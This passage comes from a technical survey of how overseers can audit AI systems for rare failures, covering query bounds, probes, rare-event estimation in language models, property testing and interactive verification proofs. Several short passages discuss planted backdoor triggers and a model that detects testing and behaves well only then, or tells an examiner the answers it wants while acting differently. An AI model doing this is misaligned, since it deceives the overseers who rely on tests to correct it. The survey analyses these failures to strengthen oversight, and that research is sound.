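With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times weaker than the bound for random tests, because it does not depend on q. If triggers are scattered at random, they are on average as rare in use as in tests, whatever inputs customers send. An auditor who assumed that the system was safe would be off by only about 0.0001 on average.

Scattered triggers can be much more common in use than in testing only if someone or something steers the inputs towards them, which takes information the auditor lacks. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such secret information can make a system fail on every input in use, even though no evaluator with realistic computing power can tell the system from a safe one by its answers.

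### Policies that earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good results. Many policies may earn the same reward and still act differently in states where the reward doesn't depend on the action, so an overseer may not know which of them a system has learned. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, ask how many queries an auditor needs to find out.

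A policy's *occupancy* is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Two policies are close if their shares of time in every set of state-action pairs differ by at most 1/H, where H is roughly the number of steps that matter. The *capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of groups needed to cover the near-optimal policies, where each group contains policies close to a common centre. It measures the number of near-optimal policies in bits, after merging those that behave almost alike.

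A query picks a state and reveals what the policy does there. A set of M policies has *b-sparse signatures* if, in every state, all but at most b of them do the same thing. Suppose the M policies are equally likely. After n queries, at most nb of them could have given an unusual answer. The deployed policy is one of these with probability at most nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it. Otherwise, M − nb policies still look the same and a guess is right with probability 1/(M − nb). Adding the two cases gives

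P(success) ≤ nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

When b = 1, this is the formula for the hidden-exception class. With M = 2²⁰ (about a million) policies, 1,000 queries succeed less than 0.1% of the time. A 90% chance of success requires 943,718 queries, which would take the retailer's auditor 393 years.

Shihab and colleagues construct an environment that meets these conditions. A starting state leads at random to one of M branches, every action earns the same reward, and each policy does something unusual on a different branch. With a million branches, any two of these policies behave differently about 0.0001% of the time. As with a single hidden exception, these differences matter only to an overseer who wants a guarantee for every input, or who fears that a branch rare in tests will be common in use.

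High capacity alone doesn't make auditing hard. Another example in the paper is a robot that crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. On an 8 × 8 grid, there are 3,432 shortest routes, or 11.7 bits. The auditor asks which way the robot goes from the first square, then asks the same about each next square on its route, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. A 13 × 13 grid has 2.7 million shortest routes, more than twice as many as the policies in the example above, but 24 queries are enough. Half the routes go each way from the first square, so the signatures are far from sparse.

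Detecting a rare trigger takes more queries when the policy acts partly at random and each query shows only one action. Suppose the trigger, if there is one, could be any of M states, and let β be the average evidence, in nats, that one sample from a normal state gives against that state being the trigger. Deciding whether a trigger exists then takes on the order of M/β samples. For example, if the policy takes some action 50% of the time in normal states and 54% of the time in the trigger state, β is about 0.0032. With 1,024 states, an overseer provably needs at least 280,000 samples to keep the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities to a third or less. If each query revealed the exact action probabilities, 1,024 queries would be enough.

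Shihab and colleagues also study an auditor who receives a list of representative policies and a set of states such that any two policies on the list differ in at least one of them. If the deployed policy matches a listed one throughout that set and stays close to it elsewhere, the auditor can identify the match with one query per state. The list therefore saves queries only if a small set of states is enough to tell its policies apart. The researchers conclude that the hard part is finding the list, but their own example suggests otherwise, because its auditor knows all M policies from the start and still needs nearly M queries.

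Developers who have a policy they trust can instead shrink the class during training by penalising the system for departing from that policy's occupancy. Among the 252 shortest routes on a 6 × 6 grid, a mild penalty left 16 within a fixed tolerance of the best score, and a penalty five times as strong left only the trusted route. But the penalty depends on how much time the system spends behaving differently from the trusted policy, so it barely discourages an unusual action in a state that the system almost never reaches.

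### What a probe of the internals adds

An overseer who can inspect a system's internals may be able to detect a trigger without judging the output. Srivastava considers a *probe*, a test that reads the network's internal activity on an input and guesses whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of normal inputs it passes, minus 1. A coin toss has γ = 0 and a perfect probe has γ = 1. According to the theorem, estimating the risk in use to within r, with failure probability δ, takes at most

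18 ln(12/δ) / (γ²r²)

inputs from use and the same number from tests. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. With r = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 61,700 inputs from each source. The trigger's rarity in tests, p, doesn't appear.

Unlike the evaluators in the other bounds, however, this one may sample inputs from deployment. An auditor who can do that doesn't need a probe, because judging the system's decisions on 738 random deployment inputs gives the same accuracy, by a standard inequality. In the Welsh example, about half of those inputs would contain the trigger.

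The proof also has a gap, because it estimates the harm from the triggered behaviour using the test inputs that the probe flags. With p = 0.0001, only about six of the 61,700 test inputs contain the trigger, while the probe wrongly flags about 6,200 others. The average loss on flagged inputs is therefore almost useless for estimating that harm.

A probe takes little compute, so it could be more useful for screening every input while the system is in use, with people judging only the inputs it flags. But someone would first have to measure how often it detects the trigger, which requires examples of triggered behaviour.

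### Estimating behaviour from the mechanism

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, describes a plan to estimate how often a network will fail, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. The group hopes to derive this estimate from the algorithm inside the network. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimated failure rate.

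The researcher calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, and gives an example from number theory. Suppose someone wants to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 do. A pollster would estimate 53% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that even and odd should be equally common and that one number's result gives no information about another's. The 1,000 checks therefore give information only about the numbers checked, and the estimate rises from 50% by about three millionths of a percentage point.

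Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its starting argument is wrong. The group replies that any large departure from a reasonable estimate must have a structural reason, which researchers could find and build into the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced a related conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*: for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

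The best evidence so far comes from simple networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They describe the input distribution by its averages, variances and covariances, plus higher-order terms for departures from a normal distribution, and calculate how each layer changes these quantities. They prove that, for a network with a fixed number of layers and w units per layer, this method needs about w times less computation than sampling if w is large and the required accuracy is high. The proof covers polynomial units, but their experiments use ReLU units.

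In networks 256 units wide, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the methods began to do worse than sampling when they tracked the highest-order terms. The advantage was largest for rare events. A method that used about as much computation as 5,695 samples estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of containing even one such event.

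Nobody has yet extended these results to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this was because their guarantees cover only random weights.

Trained networks might also be impossible to analyse after training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. By its own account, the group lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" for this part of the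 plan. In *returning to arc*, the group's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

### Estimating very small probabilities

Other methods already give estimates for trained models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced *low probability estimation*, the problem of estimating how often a model will produce an output that is too rare to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton used language models with one to four layers and estimated how often random text would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

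One approach, *importance sampling*, samples rare inputs more often than they occur, then corrects for the difference. The retailer's auditor could make Welsh claims half of the sample instead of one in 10,000, and count each error among them as 1/5,000 of an error. This works only if the auditor can find inputs that cause the failure.

*Activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need such inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary text and uses it to calculate how often that activity would produce the target token. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each internal state into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

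Importance sampling did better than the recombination method in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an overseer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

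Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method moves artificial internal states towards the target one step at a time and multiplies the steps' estimated probabilities. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, but their errors varied more from token to token. The recombination method scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as an overseer worried about catastrophe might.

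Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could work where searching for an input is infeasible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Even when it is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular code, one can estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

But even a perfect estimate of p doesn't determine q. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating p on a distribution broad enough to include every input that might occur in use. The k-fold limit for changing inputs then applies, but k may be very large. If k is a million, keeping q below 1% requires p to be below one in 100 million, and showing that takes about 300 million random tests without a failure.

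Chat models add another source of rare failures because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, they found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the questions. The automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. If it flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even for a perfectly safe model.

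Angell and colleagues then estimated the probabilities with importance sampling. They made harmful answers more common by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the results of random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Small changes in wording could change the estimates greatly. For one question, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The researchers' checks used 10,000 samples per question, too few to confirm the lower figure.

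*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. The method takes the ten test queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour, fits a straight line to how quickly queries become rarer as that likelihood rises, and extends the line. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from 30% of their reworded questions, and it predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. However, both groups of questions came from the same source. If a trigger appears in none of the test queries, the ten used to fit the line provide no evidence of it.

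### Are hidden triggers likely in trained systems?

Neither Srivastava nor Shihab and colleagues measured how often training produces hidden triggers. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case systems and don't imply that typical models behave this way. Shihab and colleagues describe their branching environment as deliberately constructed. They also applied their noisy-answer bound to agents trained for navigation and a video game, but added the triggers themselves.

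Patternless triggers may be rare. To misbehave on inputs scattered at random, a network would have to compute something like a hash, which ordinary training doesn't reward. Training rewards rules that carry over from one input to another, so a failure on one input should usually come with failures on similar ones. The results of Angell and colleagues are consistent with this. Harmful answers to a particular question may be very rare, but they occur across many questions, and repeated or reworded queries bring them out.

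But the bound for random tests doesn't depend on such strange triggers. Srivastava argues that the gap between p and q "is not exotic", because people often use systems in conditions that tests barely cover. A network could easily treat snow or Welsh differently. An overseer can guard against such failures by testing a wider range of conditions or sampling inputs from actual use, but only if someone thinks of the condition or notices the change.

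An attacker can also plant a trigger during training. Srivastava cites several studies of such backdoors in language models. Unlike the auditor, the attacker knows the trigger and can use it at will, so q can be far higher than p even if the trigger follows no pattern.

A model might use clues to detect whether it is in training or in use, and behave well only in training. Wu and Hilton describe this possibility as particularly challenging. It requires no attacker, because any difference between real use and a test can be the trigger. If the model detects this difference correctly, p is close to 0 and q is close to 1. With L = 1, Srivastava's bound for random tests then stays at about 0.25 no matter how many tests the overseer runs.

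## Verifying one claim without learning the whole system

Sometimes an overseer only wants to know whether a system has one particular property. The answer is a single bit, so the minimum of log₂ M yes/no answers for telling M functions apart doesn't apply. But in the hidden-exception class, it can still take 1,024 queries to find out whether the assistant misbehaves anywhere.

Verifying a claim is often much easier if the overseer can disregard violations that affect few inputs. *Property testing*, a branch of theoretical computer science, formalizes this allowance. A tester must have at least a 2/3 chance of accepting any function that has the property, and at least a 2/3 chance of rejecting any function that differs from every function with the property on at least a share ε of inputs. It may accept or reject functions in between. Repeating the test enough times and taking the majority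 verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as the overseer likes.

*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) studies the retailer's situation, in which many inputs are on file but each answer has a price. One property it considers is whether all inputs in the same cluster have the same right answer. The retailer might sort its claims into 5,000 kinds, by product and reason, audit one claim of each kind, and apply that decision to the rest. That would take 5,000 audits, but testing whether the shortcut is sound takes far fewer. The auditor picks a random claim and another of the same kind, and audits both. If the best single decision for each kind would still be wrong on at least 1% of claims, then at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions. By the formula for random checks, 299 pairs (598 audits) without a disagreement rule out an error rate that high at 95% confidence.

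The number would be the same for five million kinds. But if the auditor had to audit every claim drawn, the number would grow with the square root of the number of kinds, because two random claims are rarely of the same kind.

An overseer can use a test like this to check an assumption about the hypothesis class before relying on it, although the test may miss rare exceptions.

### Testing for bands without locating them

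Consider rules that reject claims in up to d separate bands of amounts. The VC dimension of this class is 2d, so the number of audits needed to learn such a rule grows with d. Balcan and colleagues proved that testing whether the right rule has this form takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ audits, whatever d is. With claims placed between 0 and 1 as before, the test works as follows:

1. Set a distance r = ε²/(32d).
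2. Pick a random claim and a second random claim within r of it, and audit both.
3. Repeat this on the order of 1/ε⁴ times, and record the share of pairs that get different decisions.
4. Accept if that share is at most dr(1 + ε/8).

The two claims in a pair can get different decisions only if the edge of a band lies between them. Each edge does so with probability at most r/2. A rule with d bands has at most 2d edges, so the decisions differ for at most a fraction dr of pairs.

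The harder half of the proof shows that a rule that splits few pairs must be close to one with d bands. It constructs a smoothed rule that, at each position, adopts the right decision shared by nearly all the claims within r. If there is no such decision, the smoothed rule copies the nearest position to the left where nearly all agree. If the original rule splits at most a share dr(1 + ε/4) of pairs, the smoothed rule differs from it on at most ε/2 of claims and has at most d(1 + ε/4) bands. Removing the shortest surplus bands changes the decision on at most another ε/2 of claims.

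The number of audits doesn't depend on d because r shrinks as d grows, which keeps dr at ε²/32. With more bands, the auditor compares claims that are closer together but doesn't need more comparisons.

The constants are large, however. With ε = 0.1, a rule with d bands splits at most one pair in 3,200, and the tester must distinguish this share from one 2.5% larger. That takes about 3.8 million pairs, even for two-thirds confidence. Learning d bands from random audits takes roughly 20d audits at the same ε, so this version of the test saves audits only if there are several hundred thousand bands. With fewer bands, the retailer can fit a rule with d bands and check it on fresh claims.

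The right rule may also match the class only approximately. According to *Active Tolerant Testing* (2017), a version of the test that uses the same number of queries also accepts rules that are within about ε³ of having d bands, ignoring constants.

For linear rules on k features, with normally distributed inputs, learning takes on the order of k labels and testing on the order of √(k log k). The test uses a statistic that measures how strongly a rule tends to give similar inputs the same answer. For linear rules, the share of yes answers determines the statistic's value. Balcan and colleagues estimate it from every pair in a single sample, so 1,000 labels provide about 500,000 pairs. Up to logarithmic factors, any tester needs at least √k labels if the inputs are random, and at least k^(1/3) if it can choose them from a pool. The constants are again large, and for 10,000 features and ε =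 0.1, Balcan and colleagues' algorithm uses hundreds of millions of labels.

For some classes of rules, testing takes about as many answers as learning. If the right rule depends on just one of k facts, about log₂ k answers identify the rule, and telling such a rule from a random function also takes on the order of log k answers.

### Help from a prover who may lie

A company that trained a system usually has far more data than an overseer, but it may have reasons to exaggerate. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) defined *PAC verification* for this situation in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. A prover proposes a rule and claims that its error rate is within ε of the best in the hypothesis class. A verifier with a small number of random labelled examples questions the prover and decides whether to accept. An honest prover must succeed with probability at least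 1 − δ. A dishonest prover, even with unlimited computing power, must get a bad rule accepted with probability at most δ.

The verifier can check part of the claim by measuring the proposed rule's error rate on random examples. If the verifier already knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, this measurement is enough. It takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, while learning takes on the order of d/ε. Otherwise, the verifier also needs evidence that no other rule in the class does much better, because a rule that errs on 15% of claims might be the best available or a poor one.

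For thresholds, the prover can supply this evidence by pointing to two groups of claims. Suppose 15% of claims are for less than £40 and deserve rejection, while another 15% are for more than £60 and deserve approval. A threshold that correctly rejects even one claim in the first group must lie below £40, so it wrongly rejects every claim in the second. Every threshold therefore errs on at least 15% of claims. The verifier needs only a modest sample to check the sizes of the two groups.

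Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules that divide the range into d stretches, each with its own threshold. The prover now names two groups in every stretch, and the verifier tests whether the whole list of 2d group sizes is accurate. This takes only about √d examples because the verifier doesn't have to estimate each size. Learning takes on the order of d examples, and estimating the best possible error rate without a prover takes nearly as many. Their guarantee allowed the proposed rule an error rate about twice the best possible. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed this factor of two for rules with d bands, again with about √d examples.

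Mutreja and Shafer also proved that for any class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples, so no class allows a larger saving in terms of d. The √d comes from a set of d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Some rule in the class is perfect if each input has a fixed answer, but every rule errs half the time if the answer is a fresh coin toss each time the input appears. The verifier can tell these cases apart only by seeing some input twice. With 10,000 inputs, 100 random examples have about a 39% chance of including a repeat.

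Sometimes the prover barely helps. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of rules that each approve exactly half of the possible inputs, of which there are on the order of d². If every input should be approved, the best rule is the one that rejects the rarest inputs. To check a claim about which rule is best, the verifier has to learn how common different inputs are. This takes on the order of d examples, about as many as learning the class.

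A prover and verifier together must do at least as much work as it takes to solve the problem without a proof, because anyone could solve it alone by playing both parts. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) uses this argument to derive lower bounds on the verifier's share of the work.

The verifier can also have the prover answer queries that the verifier couldn't make itself. It hides some inputs whose answers it already knows among the ones it sends, so a prover who lies often will probably get one of these wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues used this method to verify rules built from a small number of parity rules, with a verifier that had only random examples. Researchers widely believe that learning such rules from random examples alone takes an impractical amount of computation.

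### An audit with g = 0.01

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses similar spot checks to audit a finished model. The model's owner claims that some statement is true of a share σ of records. The auditor must usually accept the claim if the true share is within a small tolerance of σ, and usually reject it if the true share differs from σ by more than a larger tolerance. The gap g is the difference between the two tolerances.

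Imagine that a software company owns the refund assistant and claims that 70% of customers understand its explanations. Finding out whether a customer understood takes a phone call. The retailer wants to accept the claim if it is exactly right and reject it if it is off by more than one percentage point, so g = 0.01. In the simplest version of the protocol:

1. The auditor draws m = 8 ln(2/δ)/g² random records and sends them to the owner. With δ = 0.025, m is about 350,600.
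2. The owner evaluates every record and returns all the results.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these results is more than g/2, or half a percentage point, away from 70%.
4. The auditor evaluates 1,474 of the records, chosen at random, and rejects the claim if any result differs from the owner's.

Now suppose the true share differs from the claimed 70% by more than one point. With 97.5% probability, the share in the sample is within a quarter of a point of the true share. To pass the third step, the owner must report an average within half a point of 70%. The reported average then differs from the sample's true share by at least a quarter of a point, so the owner must have falsified at least 0.25% of the results. Each spot check has at least a 0.25% chance of finding a false result, and 1,474 checks find one with 97.5% probability. The chance that either the sample is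 unrepresentative or the checks miss every false result is therefore at most 5%.

By the same standard inequality, an auditor without the owner's help would need about 73,800 evaluations. At 200 phone calls a month, that would take 31 years, while the 1,474 calls needed with the owner's help take a little over seven months. In general, with that help, the number of evaluations the auditor needs grows as 1/g instead of 1/g². The owner still makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, and Couteau and colleagues proved that the two together can't make fewer.

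The auditor also has to draw the full sample. A dishonest owner can behave the same whether the true share is 70% or 72%, so the auditor can detect the difference only from its own records. The protocol therefore helps when records are plentiful and judging them is expensive. The retailer has its claims on file, but at 20,000 a month, collecting 350,600 would take almost 18 months.

The saving is smaller for claims about rare failures. Telling a 5% error rate from a 6% one takes only about 6,700 direct audits, because a sample average varies less when the true rate is near zero. If the owner claims that the assistant never makes errors, the usual 299 audits with no errors are enough. That is fewer than the 1,474 spot checks, so the owner's help doesn't reduce the number of checks needed.

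The fourth step assumes that the owner and the auditor always judge a record the same way. For evaluators who sometimes disagree, Couteau and colleagues give another version in which the auditor tolerates a certain number of mismatches. It works only if the average disagreement is less than half of g. With g = 0.01, disagreement on 0.4% of records multiplies the number of evaluations by about 25, and at 0.5% the guarantee disappears. Human judgements of whether a customer understood an explanation would probably differ more often than that.

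### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues looked for a short test of whether an agent shares a person's values. They compared it to a driving test, which an examiner can give to anyone. An agent passes if every policy that is best by its own standards is also best by the person's.

The theory assumes that the agent is rational, meaning it always takes actions that maximise some reward function. It also assumes that the person's and the agent's rewards are weighted sums of the same k known features. In each state, comparing the person's best action with a worse one gives an inequality that the agent's weights should satisfy. The tester lists these inequalities, removes those that the others imply, and asks only about the rest.

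In one example, an agent crosses an island to reach a goal. The person gives the goal a reward of 50, each step on land −1 and each step in water −50. Two questions are enough to verify any rational agent in this environment: whether it would rather go to the goal than keep walking on land, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water. If the tester can instead ask for the agent's reward in individual states, k questions are always enough for a reward with k weights, because the answers determine every weight.

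The test can be short because the assumptions rule out hidden exceptions. If an agent answered both questions correctly but still walked into the water from one particular square, it wouldn't be maximising any reward of this form. The test also assumes that the agent's answers reflect the reward that drives its actions. An agent that knows which answers the examiner wants could give them and then behave differently.

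Watching an agent's actions avoids this reliance on stated preferences, but Brown and colleagues show that no test based only on actions can establish exact alignment, because an agent that acts partly at random may act differently the next time it is in the same state. They also prove that two queries can verify alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it, so each query reveals far more than one ordinary answer.

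In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues learned a simulated person's reward function from that person's preferences between pairs of trajectories, then built a test from those preferences. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

### What has to be fixed before the test

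All these methods require an exact statement of the property. Suppose the assistant sends 1% of claims from one group of customers to fraud investigators and 2% from another. Couteau and colleagues describe two common measures of unfairness, the difference between the rates and their ratio. Here the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 50%. An audit can verify either figure, but the retailer has to decide which one matters.

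The overseer also has to choose a distribution. If a public program generates the records, the auditor needs only on the order of 1/g generated records instead of the full sample. The owner can evaluate one public set of records, and any number of auditors can then check the results. But the result applies only to generated records. If no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between generated and real records, neither does the overall error rate. For a group that makes up 5% of generated records, however, the bound on the difference in its error rate is 50 points.

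Finally, the owner must not be able to adapt to the checks. Couteau and colleagues suggest fixing the model and the questions first, then using a future lottery result to select the records. The auditor must also keep the choice of spot checks secret until the owner has reported the results. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a cryptographic scheme in which the owner commits to a model before the auditor draws fresh data, then proves, without revealing the model, that it passes. Any later update to the model requires a new audit.

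## How much chosen queries save in experiments

In theory, choosing the queries can replace thousands of random checks with ten, or save almost nothing. Researchers measure the savings for trained models by hiding the known answers to test questions and counting how many they have to uncover, using a selection rule, to reach a given accuracy.

### Checking a model's stated confidence

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studied how to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. The *calibration gap* at each level is the model's accuracy minus its confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average absolute value of this gap. The retailer would care about this error if the assistant decided confident cases on its own and passed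 the rest to the auditor.

Suppose the auditor checks n random answers, sorts them by confidence into B groups of equal width, and measures the accuracy in each. Wide groups hide differences within them. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of confidence, this adds an error of up to L/B. Narrow groups contain few answers, so chance alone produces an apparent gap of about √(εB/n), where ε is now the model's own error rate instead of a tolerance. These chance gaps don't cancel, because the measure ignores signs. The best choice of B makes the two errors equal, and each is then

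(Lε/n)^(1/3).

Wang proves that no method based on random queries does better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to query, Wang gives the error as √(ε/n). The auditor uses half the queries to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level. Knowing this, the auditor can combine the other half in a simple average in which chance errors cancel, and L no longer appears in the formula.

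The proof of this active rate is incomplete, though the rate may still be correct. The proof relies on the sign of the calibration gap being unclear only over a narrow range of confidence levels. But a limit on how fast the gap changes still allows it to be tiny everywhere, as it is in a well-calibrated model.

The passive error divided by the active error is (L²n/ε)^(1/6). For L = 2.5, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.16, Wang reports that active querying is about five times as efficient, but the formula gives 8.5. Both rates omit constants, so neither figure reliably predicts the saving.

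Wang tested the rates on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with three language models. With 2,000 chosen questions, the estimates of expected calibration error were off by 0.0091, 0.0092 and 0.0077, while the calibration errors themselves ranged from 0.12 to 0.26. As the number of questions grew, the active error fell 1.38 to 1.48 times as steeply as the passive error on a logarithmic scale, close to the theoretical 1.5, so the advantage of choosing questions increases with the number asked.

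Wang also takes the similarity of the three active errors as evidence that L doesn't matter, since the estimates of L ranged from 1.41 to 2.45. This is a weak test because the passive rate depends on L only through its cube root. Varying L over that range would change the passive rate by just 20%, and the three active errors differ by about as much.

The theory also gives a threshold for detecting poor calibration, near nε = 1. If a model errs on 1% of questions, an auditor who has seen fewer than 100 answers will often have seen no errors, and can't tell whether a stated confidence of 99% is right. This threshold grows as 1/ε, like the 3/ε rule for random checks. Measuring the calibration gap to within ε takes about L/ε² random queries or 1/ε chosen ones, ignoring constants. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 random queries or 100 chosen ones.

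Wang's conclusion that better models are harder to audit holds only if the auditor demands more precision as the model improves. For a fixed n, both formulas give smaller errors as ε falls.

Wang also reports that in 65% of MMLU's subjects, all the differences between the three models are noise. But Wang compares differences in accuracy with the error expected for calibration, which is much larger than the error expected for accuracy. In professional law, the models' accuracies differ by up to 4 percentage points on 1,534 questions. Wang's threshold there is 17.5 points, but the paper's formula for accuracy gives about 2.3, so the largest difference is probably real.

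### Three worst-case results about calibration

Wang also proves that, in the worst case, calibration can't be estimated reliably without the right answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question. It could be right on 90% of them or on none. Its outputs are the same either way, so by the two-point argument, any estimate based on them is off by at least 45 points in one of the two cases. Wang applies this to a second model acting as a judge, but the argument assumes that the judge can't work out the right answer from the question. A judge that can do arithmetic, for example, can check another model's sums, which in effect supplies imperfect labels.

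In most of Wang's tests, a model's confidence did not correlate significantly with the size of its calibration gap. However, the reported statistics imply that some of these tests compared as few as three groups of questions, too few to detect even a strong correlation.

Under a second theorem, an auditor with access to the weights and training data still faces an error of at least order √(ε/n) if this knowledge doesn't reveal how confidence relates to accuracy on new questions. Even then, this limit is as low as the active rate, so the theorem doesn't rule out that inspection could save as much as choosing the queries.

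The third result concerns systems that chain several steps. Wang multiplies the steps' values of L, so ten steps with L = 2 raise the number of random labels needed about a thousandfold. This assumes that every step amplifies changes in confidence as much as its limit allows. In a real chain of two models, the estimate of L was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for the first model alone. L doesn't appear in the active rate, so if that rate is right, choosing the queries would remove the exponential growth. An auditor who only wants the error rate of the whole chain can still use 299 random checks.

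### Averages that correct for the choice

Estimating an error rate from chosen queries requires a correction. Suppose the retailer's software flags 2,000 of the month's 20,000 claims as suspicious, and the auditor checks 100 claims from each group.

| | Suspicious claims | Ordinary claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of claims | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Share decided wrongly | 30% | 1% |
| Audits | 100 | 100 |
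| Errors found, on average | 30 | 1 |
| Claims that each audit represents | 20 | 180 |

The auditor finds 31 errors in 200 audits, or 15.5%, but the true error rate is 3.9%. The simple average is too high because suspicious claims make up half of the audits but only a tenth of all claims. The auditor corrects this by multiplying each error by the number of claims its audit represents, which gives 30 × 20 + 1 × 180 = 780 wrong decisions, or 3.9% of 20,000.

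This *importance weighting*, the same correction used in importance sampling, also makes the estimate more precise than random auditing would. The estimate's standard error is 1.0 percentage points, and random auditing would need about 370 audits to match it.

In general, an item's weight is its chance of selection under random choice divided by its actual chance. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a version that allows for the fact that the auditor never queries the same item twice. If the auditor makes M queries from a pool of N items, and the selection rule picked the m-th item with probability q, its weight is

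1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

Under random choice, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

The auditor also needs a way to guess where the errors are. Berrada and colleagues use a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts the right answers. Their method compares its predictions with the tested model's and tends to pick items on which the tested model is likely to do badly. To limit computation, they give the surrogate up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt and never update it.

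One study tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 on four tasks, such as recognising hate speech, with up to 400 labels. Choosing which examples to label made the squared error of the estimates 32% lower on average than picking them at random. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is like needing about a third fewer labels. A surrogate model a tenth of the size of the tested model often worked well.

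Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this approach did no better than random choice when models wrote out full answers instead of picking a category. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the tested model. Those questions had a low chance of selection and therefore very large weights, which made the estimates unstable.

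Their own method divides the questions into five groups, as in the refund example. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and questions whose answers vary by a similar amount go into the same group. The auditor then takes more labels from groups that are large or have inconsistent answers. This approximates *Neyman allocation*, a rule from survey statistics that makes the number of labels from each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors.

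| Benchmark | Random labels | Chosen labels for the same precision | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. Dividing labels among the groups in a better way would add little. In one set of tests on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of the squared error from random choice, and knowing the true standard deviations would have lowered that figure only to 82.8%. Larger savings would require better predictions of which questions the model gets wrong.

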